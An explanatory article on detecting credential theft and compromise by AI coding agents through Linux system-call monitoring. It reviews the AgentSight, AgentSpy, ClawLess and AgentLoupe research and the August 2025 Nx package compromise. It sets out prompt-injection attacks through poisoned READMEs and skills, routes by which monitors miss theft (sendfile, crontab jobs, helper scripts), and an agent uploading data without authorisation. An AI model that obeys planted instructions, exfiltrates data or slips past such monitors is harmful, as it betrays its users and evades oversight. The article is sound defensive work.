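# Detecting data theft and compromise by AI agents from their system calls

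## What a system call is and what a monitor sees of an agent

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, so that the model's text can lead to actions on a computer, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page. Coding agents such as Claude Code usually run with the permissions of the person who started them, so they can open that person's private keys and contact any machine that person could reach. An attacker can exploit these permissions by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads and then follows, which is called prompt injection, or by tampering with a software package that the agent runs. The attacker often aims to send data somewhere its owner did not authorise, which is called exfiltration, or to gain lasting access to the machine.

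An agent's own log may contain no sign of data theft or compromise. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third-party tool package that does the job the user asked for and also copies a credential file to an attacker's server. The conversation between user and model shows only the job. But to open the file and connect to the server, the package has to send requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and network connections.

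A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system's kernel. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)*, part of the standard reference manual for Linux, describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel" and lists several hundred of them. Each has a name, some arguments and a return value. The call `openat` opens a file, `execve` runs a program and `connect` contacts another machine. Software can record these calls as they happen, and some software can refuse them. Researchers have looked for intruders in such records since the 1990s. Agents make the task harder because their normal work includes starting shells, reading files all over a project and talking to remote machines.

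### From the model's text to the kernel

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests. The model responds with a tool call, a text instruction for the agent software to carry out. In this case, the instruction is to run `pytest`, a common test program for Python. The invented and simplified trace below shows what happens next. Each entry gives the process number in brackets, then the call, its arguments and its return value.

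```
[100] read(7, <encrypted reply>, 16384)                   = 1843
[100] pipe2([9, 10], O_CLOEXEC)                           = 0
[100] clone(...)                                          = 101
[101] dup2(10, 1)                                         = 1
[101] execve("/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", "pytest"], ...)  = 0
[101] execve("/usr/bin/pytest", ["pytest"], ...)          = 0
[101] openat(AT_FDCWD, "tests/test_login.py", O_RDONLY)   = 3
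[101] read(3, "def test_login"..., 4096)                  = 912
[101] write(1, "12 passed", 9)                            = 9
[100] read(9, "12 passed", 4096)                          = 9
[100] write(7, <encrypted result>, 2210)                  = 2210
```

Process 100 is the agent. The 7 in its first line is a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file or network connection. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* describes it as an index into the process's own table of open descriptors, so descriptor 7 in an unrelated process is independent of this one. Here, the agent opened descriptor 7 at startup as its connection to the model's provider. The model's reply arrives over that connection encrypted, so the tool call inside it is unreadable at this point.

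The agent then creates a pipe, a one-way channel between processes, and calls `clone` to create a child process, number 101. The child starts with copies of the parent's open descriptors, according to Debian's copy of the manual. It calls `dup2` to make descriptor 1, where programs send their normal output, refer to the pipe. It then calls `execve` to run a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026) specifies that this call replaces the running program with a new one, so the process keeps its number. The child calls `execve` a second time here, because a shell with a single command to run can replace itself with that command. With a longer command line, the shell would create further children.

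The test program opens a test file, receives descriptor 3, and reads from it. (A real run opens many more files, mostly libraries.) The program then writes its result into the pipe. The agent reads the result from the pipe and sends it to the model over descriptor 7.

The trace contains two `write` calls, one of which sends data off the machine. A monitor can't tell which from the name alone. It must use earlier calls to determine that descriptor 1 is a pipe and descriptor 7 is a network connection. The trace contains no `connect` because the connection was already open, so a rule that flags new connections would not detect the test results leaving the computer. The rule would also miss the theft of a password file if the agent had read the file and included its contents in the next message to the model.

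A monitor must also identify which calls on a busy machine belong to the agent. It usually does this using the process tree, which consists of the agent and all the programs it started, directly or indirectly. Each `clone` call links a child process to its parent, and a tracer can follow those links. King and colleagues ran each agent session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own process numbers, and attached one tracer to the root of the tree. They checked the method on 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none of the 8,240 recorded events in the wrong session's log.

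But a monitor that follows only the agent's process tree can miss activity that the agent sets up. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds an entry to the crontab, the list of jobs that a Linux machine runs on a schedule. An hour later, the system's scheduler starts the job. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, so the monitor misses the job.

### How harmful actions appear

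The table lists the usual calls for six kinds of harmful action. The third column matters most because the names of the calls alone almost never distinguish an attack from normal work.

| Harmful action | Typical calls | What carries the meaning | A legitimate action that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential-file access | `openat`, then `read` or `mmap` | The path (a private key, a cloud login file) and the program that opens it | `git` reading a private key in order to fetch code |
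| Exfiltration | `openat` and `read`, then `connect` and `sendto`, `sendmsg` or `write`; or `sendfile` | The destination address, and what the process read beforehand | Uploading a build; sending a source file to the model as context |
| Unexpected shell | `clone`, `execve` | The program path, its arguments and the parent process | The agent running the project's tests |
| Remote-controlled shell | `connect`, `dup2`, `execve` | A shell whose input and output descriptors refer to a network connection, and the address at the other end | A remote-login or remote-development session |
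| Persistence | `openat` for writing, `write`, `rename`; later an `execve` by another parent | The path (crontab, shell start-up file, the agent's own instruction file) | Setting up a nightly backup that the user asked for |
| Privilege change | `execve` of a set-user-ID program, `setuid`, `capset`, `ptrace` | The file's owner and mode, the new user number, the target process | Installing a package with `sudo`; attaching a debugger |

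(A set-user-ID program is one that runs with the authority of the file's owner, often the administrator, whoever starts it. The call `ptrace` lets one process inspect and control another.)

A monitor can detect the reading of a credential file from a single call if someone has listed the sensitive paths in advance. Detecting exfiltration takes at least two events in a particular order. For example, one of the conditions King and colleagues use to recognise that an attack took effect is an `openat` on a credential file followed by a `sendto` to their stand-in for the attacker's server. The evidence of a remote-controlled shell is the link between a shell and a network connection, each of which is ordinary on its own.

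How well a rule for ordinary servers works on agents depends on which row of the table it covers. *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025) describes a container monitor with a rule that blocks any attempt to run a known shell or network utility. That rule makes sense in a container that serves a database, where nothing should ever start a shell. On a coding agent, it would stop the test run above at its fifth line. The monitor's rule against opening `/etc/shadow`, the file of scrambled passwords, would work much better on agents because few of their tasks need that file.

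Ghimire and colleagues tested the monitor on only a handful of attacks. It detected and blocked all of them and raised one false alarm, on a harmless diagnostic script that used `ptrace`. They say the other rules raised no false alarms because nothing benign matched them during the test. Coding agents are harder to monitor because their legitimate sessions can look like malicious ones. King and colleagues made sure that the legitimate sessions in their collection start subprocesses, walk through the file system and, where the tools require it, contact outside machines, as the malicious ones do.

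System calls alone may not show whether an agent is setting up persistence for an attacker. Bao and colleagues point out that a write to the system crontab is benign or malicious only relative to the request that led to it. Scheduling a nightly backup and scheduling a job that maintains an attacker's access can produce the same calls with the same kinds of argument. This gap between what was done, which system calls show, and why it was done is called the semantic gap. *AgentSight* (2025) presents one way to narrow it, using a monitor that captures the agent's traffic with the model in readable form, at the encryption library, and pairs it with the system calls that follow. AgentLoupe also captures both kinds of evidence.

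### One action, several calls

Linux often has more than one call for the same job. A program can open a file with `open`, `openat` or `openat2`. Version 2.6.16 of the kernel introduced `openat`, and version 5.6 introduced `openat2`, which the Arch Linux manual describes as a superset of `openat`. A program can also start a program with `execve` or `execveat`, create a process with `fork`, `vfork`, `clone` or `clone3`, and send data out with `write`, `sendto`, `sendmsg`, `sendmmsg` and other calls.

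Programmers usually call a library function, and the library's code determines which system call is made. The function and the system call usually share a name, but not always, so a rule written from a program's source code may name a call that never occurs when the program runs. The `/etc/shadow` rule of Ghimire and colleagues names only `open`. Taken literally, it would miss a program whose library uses `openat`, as current versions of the main C library do. A rule has to cover every call that has the same effect.

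Reading a file has its own family, and its members leave quite different traces. With `read`, the kernel copies part of the file into the program's memory, one call per portion. With `mmap`, the kernel makes the file appear as a region of memory, and the program then looks at it without any further system calls. With `sendfile` the data need not enter the program's memory at all: Linux man-pages' *sendfile(2)* describes a copy from one descriptor to another inside the kernel, up to about 2.1 gigabytes in a single call. Web servers use it to deliver files quickly. For a monitor the result looks like this:

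```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "build.tar", O_RDONLY)  = 3
sendfile(7, 3, NULL, 48213)              = 48213
```

A 48,213-byte file has gone out over connection 7, but the trace contains no `read` or `sendto` calls, so a rule that matches a read followed by a send would miss the transfer.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a design for confining agents, handles this by writing its rules about permissions instead of calls. Its policies state whether an agent may read, write, append to, execute or only refer to a given object, and a translation step maps each system call to the permissions it needs. `open` and `openat` do almost the same thing, so a policy about permissions does not have to distinguish them. `sendfile` needs two permissions, Read on the source and Write on the destination. In the example, the monitor has to find out that descriptor 3 is `build.tar` and that descriptor 7 is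 a connection to some address, then check a permission for each. The paper's sample check for `read` does half of this by taking the descriptor from the call's arguments and looking up its path.

The double check matters for another ClawLess policy, which withdraws an agent's permission to write to outbound connections once it has read a sensitive file. When an agent uses `read` and then `sendto`, the monitor can withdraw the permission between the two calls. `sendfile` reads and sends in a single call, so a monitor that updated its records only afterwards would be too late to block the transfer.

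Lu and colleagues argue that the system-call interface has become stable enough to make a complete mapping feasible. That is plausible for any one kernel version, but less so over time. The manual lists calls added during the 5.x series, including `clone3`, `openat2` and `process_madvise`, so somebody has to keep the mapping up to date. The ClawLess paper reports no experiments, so whether its table covers everything an agent can do is still unknown.

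### Where a monitor can stand

A system call begins when a program makes a request and ends when the kernel returns a result. Observation tools differ in which of these events they record and in whether they can intervene between them.

| Observation point | The attempt | The outcome | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strace | Yes, with arguments | Yes, as the return value | Not in normal use |
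| Linux audit system | Yes, but in a record that the kernel completes when the call ends | Yes, as success or failure and a return value | No |
| eBPF tracepoints | Yes, at the entry point | Yes, at the exit point | Not by themselves, though a program there can have the process killed |
| LSM hooks | Only attempts that passed earlier checks | No | Yes |

The oldest of these in common use is strace, a debugging tool that began on SunOS and came to Linux in the early 1990s. It pauses the traced process around each call, and one option makes it follow every child process as well. Linux man-pages' *strace(1)* gives an example of a failed call:

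```
open("/foo/bar", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
```

Failed calls are useful for detection. An agent that looks for cloud credentials in ten well-known locations and finds nothing has stolen nothing, but the ten failed calls show what it was looking for. By default, strace prints only the first 32 bytes of a string, which would cut off many of the shell commands an agent writes. King and colleagues kept arguments and paths in full. According to the manual, a traced process also runs more slowly, and a process can create a child that strace does not trace. These are reasons to treat strace as a research instrument. It can also make chosen calls fail, but that feature is for testing how programs handle errors.

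The audit system is the kernel's built-in logging service. An administrator sets rules for which calls to log, and for each matching call the kernel records the process, its user, the result and, where relevant, the file path. It is well suited to investigating an incident afterwards.

Most recent research on agents uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe. These programs can attach to tracepoints, which are fixed places in the kernel's code where events can be observed. Every system call has a tracepoint at its entry and another at its exit. ClawLess attaches at the entry, where the arguments are available but the call has not yet run. To record the outcome as well, a monitor must also attach at the exit and match each exit event to its entry event.

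*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) notes in its survey of tracing methods that eBPF does its checking inside the kernel, which avoids much of the switching back and forth that makes strace slow. Bao and colleagues measured the slowdown from monitoring on three Claude Code tasks, averaging five runs of each. AgentSight lengthened the tasks by 1.7 to 4.5 per cent, and their own AgentLoupe, which tracks more, by 4.5 to 8 per cent.

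A Linux Security Modules (LSM) hook is a point in the kernel where a security module can refuse an operation before it happens. An eBPF program can also attach there, and its return value decides whether the operation goes ahead. LSM hooks sit deeper in the kernel than the entry tracepoint. By the time the hook for opening files runs, the kernel has already worked out which file the path refers to, so the program receives the file itself and not just the path as text. `open`, `openat` and `openat2` all lead to this hook, so one program attached to it covers all three calls.

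However, a hook does not see attempts that fail before the kernel reaches it. If a file does not exist, the kernel never calls the hook for opening it, so a monitor using only that hook would miss the ten failed searches for credentials. The hook also doesn't show whether an operation it allowed then succeeded. A monitor that needs to both block operations and record a full history has to combine a hook with tracepoints.

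Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* recommends observing first, then alerting, then enforcing on this basis, without changing the agent. Tigera sells security software for such deployments, so its description of the record as "tamper-resistant" deserves some caution. It does acknowledge that eBPF cannot interpret a prompt and that text inside an encrypted message must be inspected elsewhere.

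Another mechanism, seccomp, refuses calls but records little about them. Container software commonly uses it to block calls that a program should never need. A seccomp filter can compare numeric arguments, so Ghimire and colleagues overstate its limits when they write that it ignores arguments altogether. However, the filter cannot follow a pointer to the text of a path, so it cannot allow one file while forbidding another.

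### Rules, baselines and error rates

A detector can use signature rules or a behavioural baseline to decide which recorded system calls should raise an alert. A signature rule is a fixed condition on system calls and their arguments that raises an alert when met, for instance "a program other than `git` or `ssh` in the agent's process tree opens a private key". An analyst can see at once why such a rule fired, but it catches only what its author thought of. A behavioural baseline is a record of normal activity against which a detector measures deviations. If a project's test runs have never contacted an outside machine, one that does stands out even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Baselines are harder to build for agents because their normal activity varies so much. Bao and colleagues note that the same request can expand into a different set of system actions on each run, so a baseline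 drawn from a few runs will flag many harmless ones.

Detectors of both kinds can miss attacks or flag legitimate activity. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it flags. Many detectors give each case a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

For example, a detector might score nine agent sessions, four with an attack and five legitimate. The attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the legitimate sessions score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If sessions scoring above 0.5 raise an alarm, the detector catches three of the four attacks, a true-positive rate of 75 per cent, and wrongly flags one of the five legitimate sessions, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last attack and raises the true-positive rate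 to 100 per cent, but it also flags the legitimate session that scored 0.4, which doubles the false-positive rate to 40 per cent.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen legitimate session, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the example, the 4 attacks and 5 legitimate sessions form 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five legitimate sessions, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

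AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can overstate how well they work in practice. An operator runs a detector at one threshold, usually a strict one, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of attacks at that threshold.

These figures also depend on what counts as one case. King and colleagues score whole sessions, which average about 3,500 recorded events each. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a detector that judges whole sessions raises one false alarm per thousand legitimate sessions, while one that judges each event separately raises three or four in an average session.

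## A test in which a poisoned README makes an agent send out a password file

In August 2025, Yusheng Zheng and three colleagues published *AgentSight*, a paper that tests a monitor of the same name on a staged theft. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README, which explains how to install and use the program, directed the agent to a web page with a prompt hidden in its HTML. The prompt got the agent to read `/etc/passwd` and send it to a collection server, using a command disguised as a necessary build step.

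The file `/etc/passwd` lists the accounts on a Linux machine, and any user can read it. Despite its name, it normally contains no passwords on modern systems. It is a harmless stand-in for a private key or cloud credential, which an agent with its user's permissions could have sent in the same way.

Other researchers have since used similar tests. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents working in poisoned projects, uses the same theft of `/etc/passwd` as the attack in every test. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) plants instructions in the requirements or setup sections of 500 real READMEs, on the reasoning that people rarely hesitate to follow instructions there.

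Text that could steer an agent is rare in public code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched two million READMEs on GitHub and found hidden text in 5.1 per cent of them. A language model flagged hidden text in 1,864 repositories, roughly one in a thousand, as able to steer an agent. The count is deliberately broad and includes text written with innocent intent, but a search of READMEs would miss a prompt hidden on a linked page, as in the AgentSight test.

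### The theft as a sequence of system calls

The trace below is an invented example of such an attack, not a recording from the test. It leaves out process creation, library files and the agent's own traffic with the model.

```
 1 [201] execve("/usr/bin/git", ["git", "clone", ...], ...)    = 0
 2 [100] openat(AT_FDCWD, "parser/README.md", O_RDONLY)        = 11
 3 [202] execve("/usr/bin/curl", ["curl", <page in README>])   = 0
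 4 [202] connect(5, 198.51.100.20:443)                         = 0
 5 [203] execve("/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", <"build step">])   = 0
 6 [204] execve("/usr/bin/curl", [...], ...)                   = 0
 7 [204] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/etc/passwd", O_RDONLY)             = 3
 8 [204] read(3, "root:x:0:0:root"..., 65536)                  = 1874
 9 [204] connect(5, 203.0.113.9:443)                           = 0
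10 [204] write(5, <encrypted data>, 2096)                      = 2096
11 [205] execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make"], ...)                = 0
```

Process 100 is the agent. It downloads the project, reads the README and uses `curl`, a program that transfers data over the web, to fetch the page. Between lines 4 and 5, the agent passes the page's text to the model, which returns the disguised command. The shell runs that command in line 5. A second `curl` then reads the account list, connects to a new address and sends 2,096 bytes. The real build begins in line 11, so the user's task still gets done.

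Nothing in lines 1 to 4 is unusual for an agent that follows build instructions. Line 7 isn't alarming either, because ordinary programs routinely open `/etc/passwd` to turn a user number into a name. Line 9 is the first reasonable ground for suspicion, because a process that has just read `/etc/passwd` connects to an address that the build doesn't otherwise use.

The calls up to line 9 could still have an innocent explanation. The remote-login program `ssh` typically looks up the current user in `/etc/passwd` and then connects to another machine, so a developer who fetches code over SSH can produce the same two calls in the same order. A rule that flagged every such pair would raise an alarm at each fetch. The program and the destination make line 9 more suspicious than an ordinary SSH connection. Line 10 adds to the evidence of theft, because the amount sent is slightly more than the size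 of the file.

A monitor that records the full text of commands may be able to flag line 5 as suspicious if the command names both the file and the server. But an attacker can put the command in a script. *Beyond the Payload* tests both versions of its attack, one with the command in plain view and one with only a call to a helper script stored deeper in the project. In the second version, line 5 would show little more than the script's name.

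*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of such a script. The paper's system runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records its system calls. In the example, the agent runs a script that supposedly refreshes a cache, and the agent's log shows one successful tool call. But the system calls show `curl` opening a private SSH key and connecting to an outside host. Here it is reasonable to be suspicious as soon as `curl` opens the file, because it rarely has a good reason to read a private key.

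### Joining the model's traffic to kernel events

The agent encrypts outgoing text with the encryption library's `SSL_write` function and receives decrypted replies from `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches an eBPF program to these functions to copy the unencrypted text. Replies often arrive in fragments, so a program outside the kernel reassembles them.

This works only if the monitor finds the right copy of the library. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js, a common platform for running JavaScript, have the library built into their own program files, so a probe on the system's shared copy captures nothing from them. According to the documentation of a later version, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the tool now finds these program files and attaches to them directly, but eBPF cannot trace Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. For Cursor, the tool reads the session files that the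 editor saves, so it relies on the agent software's own record of what it did.

In the kernel, other eBPF programs record each program that starts and watch selected system calls. *AgentSight* gives `openat2`, `connect` and `execve` as examples. A filter in the kernel follows process creation and discards events from outside the agent's process tree. File-open and connection events would cover lines 7 and 9 of the trace if the monitor also covers `openat`, but they would not show how much data was sent out in line 10.

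The monitor then has to work out which model reply led to which events, and it combines three kinds of evidence:

- **Process lineage.** The `curl` in line 6 descends from the shell in line 5, which descends from the agent. This ties the event to the agent but not to a particular reply, and a long session may contain hundreds of replies.
- **Time.** AgentSight looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply.
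- **Matching arguments.** If a reply contains the path `/etc/passwd` and the next `openat` has the same path among its arguments, the reply very probably caused the call. The same goes for commands and web addresses.

A half-second window suits an agent that runs each command as soon as it arrives. If a developer takes three seconds to approve a command, it starts outside the window. The later steps of a long build also fall outside it. The monitor must then rely on lineage and arguments, and a helper script may leave no arguments to match. *AgentSight* does not explain how the monitor weighs the evidence in such cases.

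Bao and colleagues make a related criticism of AgentSight with their crontab attack, whose delayed job runs outside both the time window and the process tree. Their AgentLoupe therefore labels the files an agent writes, and *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks files as well as processes. The criticism follows from AgentSight's design, but Bao and colleagues have not confirmed it by running AgentSight and AgentLoupe on the attack, which they list as future work.

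In the staged theft, AgentSight recorded 521 events, from when the agent fetched the page to when it sent the file, and merged them into 37. It then passed the merged trace to a second language model with a prompt to act as a security analyst. That model returned a high-confidence attack score and a finding that the agent's actions were inconsistent with its stated goal.

### The same calls for a different purpose

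System calls do not record the agent's stated goal. If an administrator asked an agent to send a machine's account list to the company's inventory server, the agent could produce lines 5 to 10 again with only the command text and the destination changed. To distinguish this transfer from theft, a monitor limited to system calls would need a record, made in advance, that the destination belongs to the company.

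This is the semantic gap, and the model traffic can help close it by showing where the request for the transfer came from. In the administrator's session the user requests the transfer, whereas in the staged attack the user asks for a build and the request for the transfer first appears in the text of a web page.

Agents sometimes send data out without permission even when there is no attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. With no planted instruction to detect, a monitor could identify the upload as a violation only by checking it against what the user had authorised, and users don't always spell that out.

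The paper on *ActPlane*, a later system by the same lead author, gives some idea of how often a rule needs such context (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and extracted 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. They classed 1,127 as checkable from system events or file contents. Of these, only 26 per cent spelled out all the commands and paths involved, while 64 per cent required knowledge of the project and 9 per cent required knowledge of the current task.

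Policies that depend on the order of events or the movement of data were the least complete, with 95 per cent needing outside context. One of them, "Data read from .env must not reach the network", forbids the read-then-send pattern. Projects commonly keep secrets in a `.env` file. Most policies of this type concern development routines, such as running tests before saving a change, so the percentages may not apply to rules about theft.

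### One attack and no legitimate sessions

*AgentSight* reports no false-positive rate because it did not test the second model on a set of legitimate sessions. A model that called every trace an attack would also have passed the test. The paper's other two cases concern an agent stuck repeating a failed web search and six agents that delayed one another, so they don't show how often the model would mistake legitimate sessions for attacks.

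The single success is also weak evidence of the true-positive rate, because a detector that catches half of all such attacks would have an even chance of passing one trial. This trial was probably one of the easier ones, since building a C program gives an agent no plausible reason to send an account list to a stranger. Data theft is harder to recognise when the user's task already involves uploading files.

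The authors revised the paper once, later that month. The documentation for version 1.0.29 describes the software as a tool for tracing, profiling and auditing agents, and doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates either.

A better test runs the same tasks with and without an attack, as Bühler and colleagues did for AgentSpy. They took five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills (skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18. It raised no alert in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry out an attack.

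That is a good result, but 32 runs are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the runs were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 9 per cent of legitimate runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 32. The runs also came from only five tasks.

AgentSpy did this without reading the model's traffic. It applies fixed rules to single system calls and has a list of permitted hosts that its operator can extend for each task. Because the list records in advance where the task has reason to connect, it gives AgentSpy some of the information about the task's purpose that AgentSight gets from the model's traffic. Maintaining the list is practical when the tasks are known beforehand, but it would be much harder for a developer who gives an agent a different job every ten minutes.

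In all four attacks that AgentSpy missed, the script added a malicious address to the project's Git settings, where the agent might later send code. The change stayed inside the project folder and the agent never used the address, so no rule matched. Bühler and colleagues point out that adding such an address is harmful only in some tasks. A monitor that also read the user's request might have caught it, but neither study tested this. King and colleagues found that nobody had systematically measured the gain from combining the two kinds of evidence, so they ran an experiment to measure it.

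A language model used as the judge also has a weakness that fixed rules don't have. The judge has to read the model traffic to learn the purpose of an action, and in this attack the traffic includes the attacker's hidden prompt. Bühler and colleagues warn that planted text can mislead such judges, and that the judges' verdicts can vary from run to run. *AgentSight* reports no tests in which the judge was attacked or judged the same trace more than once.

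### Slowdown and delay

The AgentSight team measured how much the monitor slowed Claude Code on three ordinary tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

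The average is 2.9 per cent, which the abstract gives as less than 3 per cent, although two of the three tasks exceeded that figure. Differences this small are hard to measure because an agent's running time varies so much. When Bühler and colleagues timed tasks with and without their own monitoring tools, the standard deviation over ten runs ranged from 7 to 85 per cent of the median. They calculated that they would need at least 30 runs with monitoring and 30 without to confirm the differences they saw. Three runs are enough to suggest that AgentSight doesn't slow an agent drastically, but too few to distinguish a 1 per cent slowdown from a 5 per cent one. The five-run measurements by Bao and colleagues fall in the same range.

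The second model works asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for its verdict. This keeps the agent fast, but AgentSight cannot stop the theft. Lines 7 to 10 of the trace would normally take well under a second. AgentSight has to assemble the trace and then wait for the second model to analyse it, and the paper does not report how long that takes. If the stolen file were a private key, a late verdict would still let the owner revoke the key, and the trace would show which key was sent and to what address. To prevent the loss, a monitor has to reach a verdict before the data leaves. ActPlane moves in that direction by enforcing its rules inside the kernel.

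## The Nx package compromise of August 2025

The AgentSight theft was a staged test, but a real theft followed later that month. Developers install Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects, from the public package registry npm. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx there. Installing one of them ran a script that collected keys and access tokens, strings that a program presents in place of a password. The script also looked for three AI coding agents on the machine and used any it found to search for more. It then posted what it had collected in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

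OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), a database entry that reproduces the maintainers' security advisory, records the first malicious version at 6:32 pm Eastern time and the removal of most versions at 10:44 pm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' post-mortem, likewise puts the exposure at four hours. Two related packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025) puts the exposure at 5 hours and 20 minutes, which matches the time until the maintainers revoked the compromised account's access.

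Two days earlier, the attacker had stolen the token for publishing Nx by hiding commands in the title of a proposed code change, where an automated check ran them. Some victims never chose to install Nx. According to the advisory, an Nx extension for the editor VS Code fetched the latest Nx release whenever the editor opened, to check its version number.

Two security companies analysed the leaked data. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025) report different counts, probably in large part because they used different samples.

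| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| Distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid when checked |
| Victims with an AI agent installed | Roughly 50% | 33% |
| Success of the agents' search | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted machines had the file list |
| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

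The agents contributed little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the script took with the agents' help, so most of the stolen secrets came from places the script searched by itself. Almost a quarter of the Claude runs ended in a refusal.

From 28 August, attackers used the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which accounts for the last row of the table. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attacker who used one developer's token to gain administrator rights over a company's cloud systems in under 72 hours. The attacker copied files and destroyed production systems before the company contained the intrusion.

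### A reconstruction of the attack in system calls

The trace below is reconstructed from the script's source code, which Kurmi published. It shows the main calls the script would make on a Linux machine with Claude Code installed, leaving out return values, library files and repeated steps. GitGuardian found that 85 per cent of the infected machines ran macOS. The script took the same steps there, but some of the underlying calls differ.

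```
 1 [300] execve("/usr/bin/npm", ["npm", "install"], ...)
 2 [301] execve("/bin/sh", ["sh", "-c", "node telemetry.js"], ...)
 3 [301] execve("/usr/bin/node", ["node", "telemetry.js"], ...)
 4 [302] execve("/usr/bin/which", ["which", "claude"], ...)
 5 [305] execve("/usr/local/bin/claude", ["claude", <options, task>], ...)
 6 [306] execve("/usr/bin/find", ["find", "/home/dev", ...], ...)
 7 [306] getdents64(5, <names of the files in .ssh>, ...)
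 8 [305] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/tmp/inventory.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT, ...)
 9 [308] execve("/usr/bin/gh", ["gh", "auth", "token"], ...)
10 [301] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/.npmrc", O_RDONLY)
11 [301] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/.bashrc", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_APPEND, ...)
12 [301] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/tmp/inventory.txt", O_RDONLY)
13 [301] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/.ssh/id_rsa", O_RDONLY)
14 [301] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/shop/.env", O_RDONLY)
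15 [301] connect(22, <address of api.github.com>:443)
16 [301] write(22, <encrypted data>, ...)
```

Process 301 is the malicious script. It checks whether each agent is installed (line 4 shows the first of three lookups), then starts the ones it finds and gives them the task of listing the paths of interesting files. Lines 6 to 8 are the least certain part because the search method depends on the model. The `getdents64` call lists a folder's contents.

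The script then runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, to get the user's token, and reads the npm settings file. Line 11 adds a shutdown command to the shell's start-up file, so that opening a new terminal tries to switch the machine off. Finally, the script reads every file on the agent's list and uploads the contents.

Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran one of the malicious versions on a hosted build machine with its own monitoring tool running. The tool recorded `npm install` as process 2596, the script below it as process 2610, and then the `gh` command and calls to GitHub. These records support lines 1 to 3, 9 and 15. Kurmi doesn't mention an agent when describing the run, so the evidence for lines 5 to 8 is the source code and the file lists from victims' machines.

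The trace doesn't show part of the theft. The script copied all its environment variables, which are settings that a process receives when it starts and often include access tokens. These were already in the process's memory, so the script needed system calls only to upload them, not to read them.

### An agent started by an install script

Developers usually start a coding agent from a terminal or an editor. In line 5, the agent's parent process is a script that npm runs during installation, and it is hard to think of a good reason for that. Lines 1 to 3 are much weaker evidence, since many legitimate packages run a script during installation, for instance to compile part of their code.

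A monitor can check for this by following the process tree upwards from each new agent and looking for a package manager's install script. The check doesn't depend on the wording of the agent's task, which matters because Wiz found three versions of the task in the malicious packages, one of which claimed that the agent was doing an authorised security test. A monitor can also look for the options that the script used to switch off the agents' safety prompts, and the security company Sysdig has written rules for this.

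The check should also work when a coding agent installs the package, which the advisory lists as a less obvious way to be infected. The monitor would then record an agent starting a shell, which starts npm, which starts the install script, which starts a second agent. Agents may start other agents for legitimate reasons, so the suspicious part is the install script between them.

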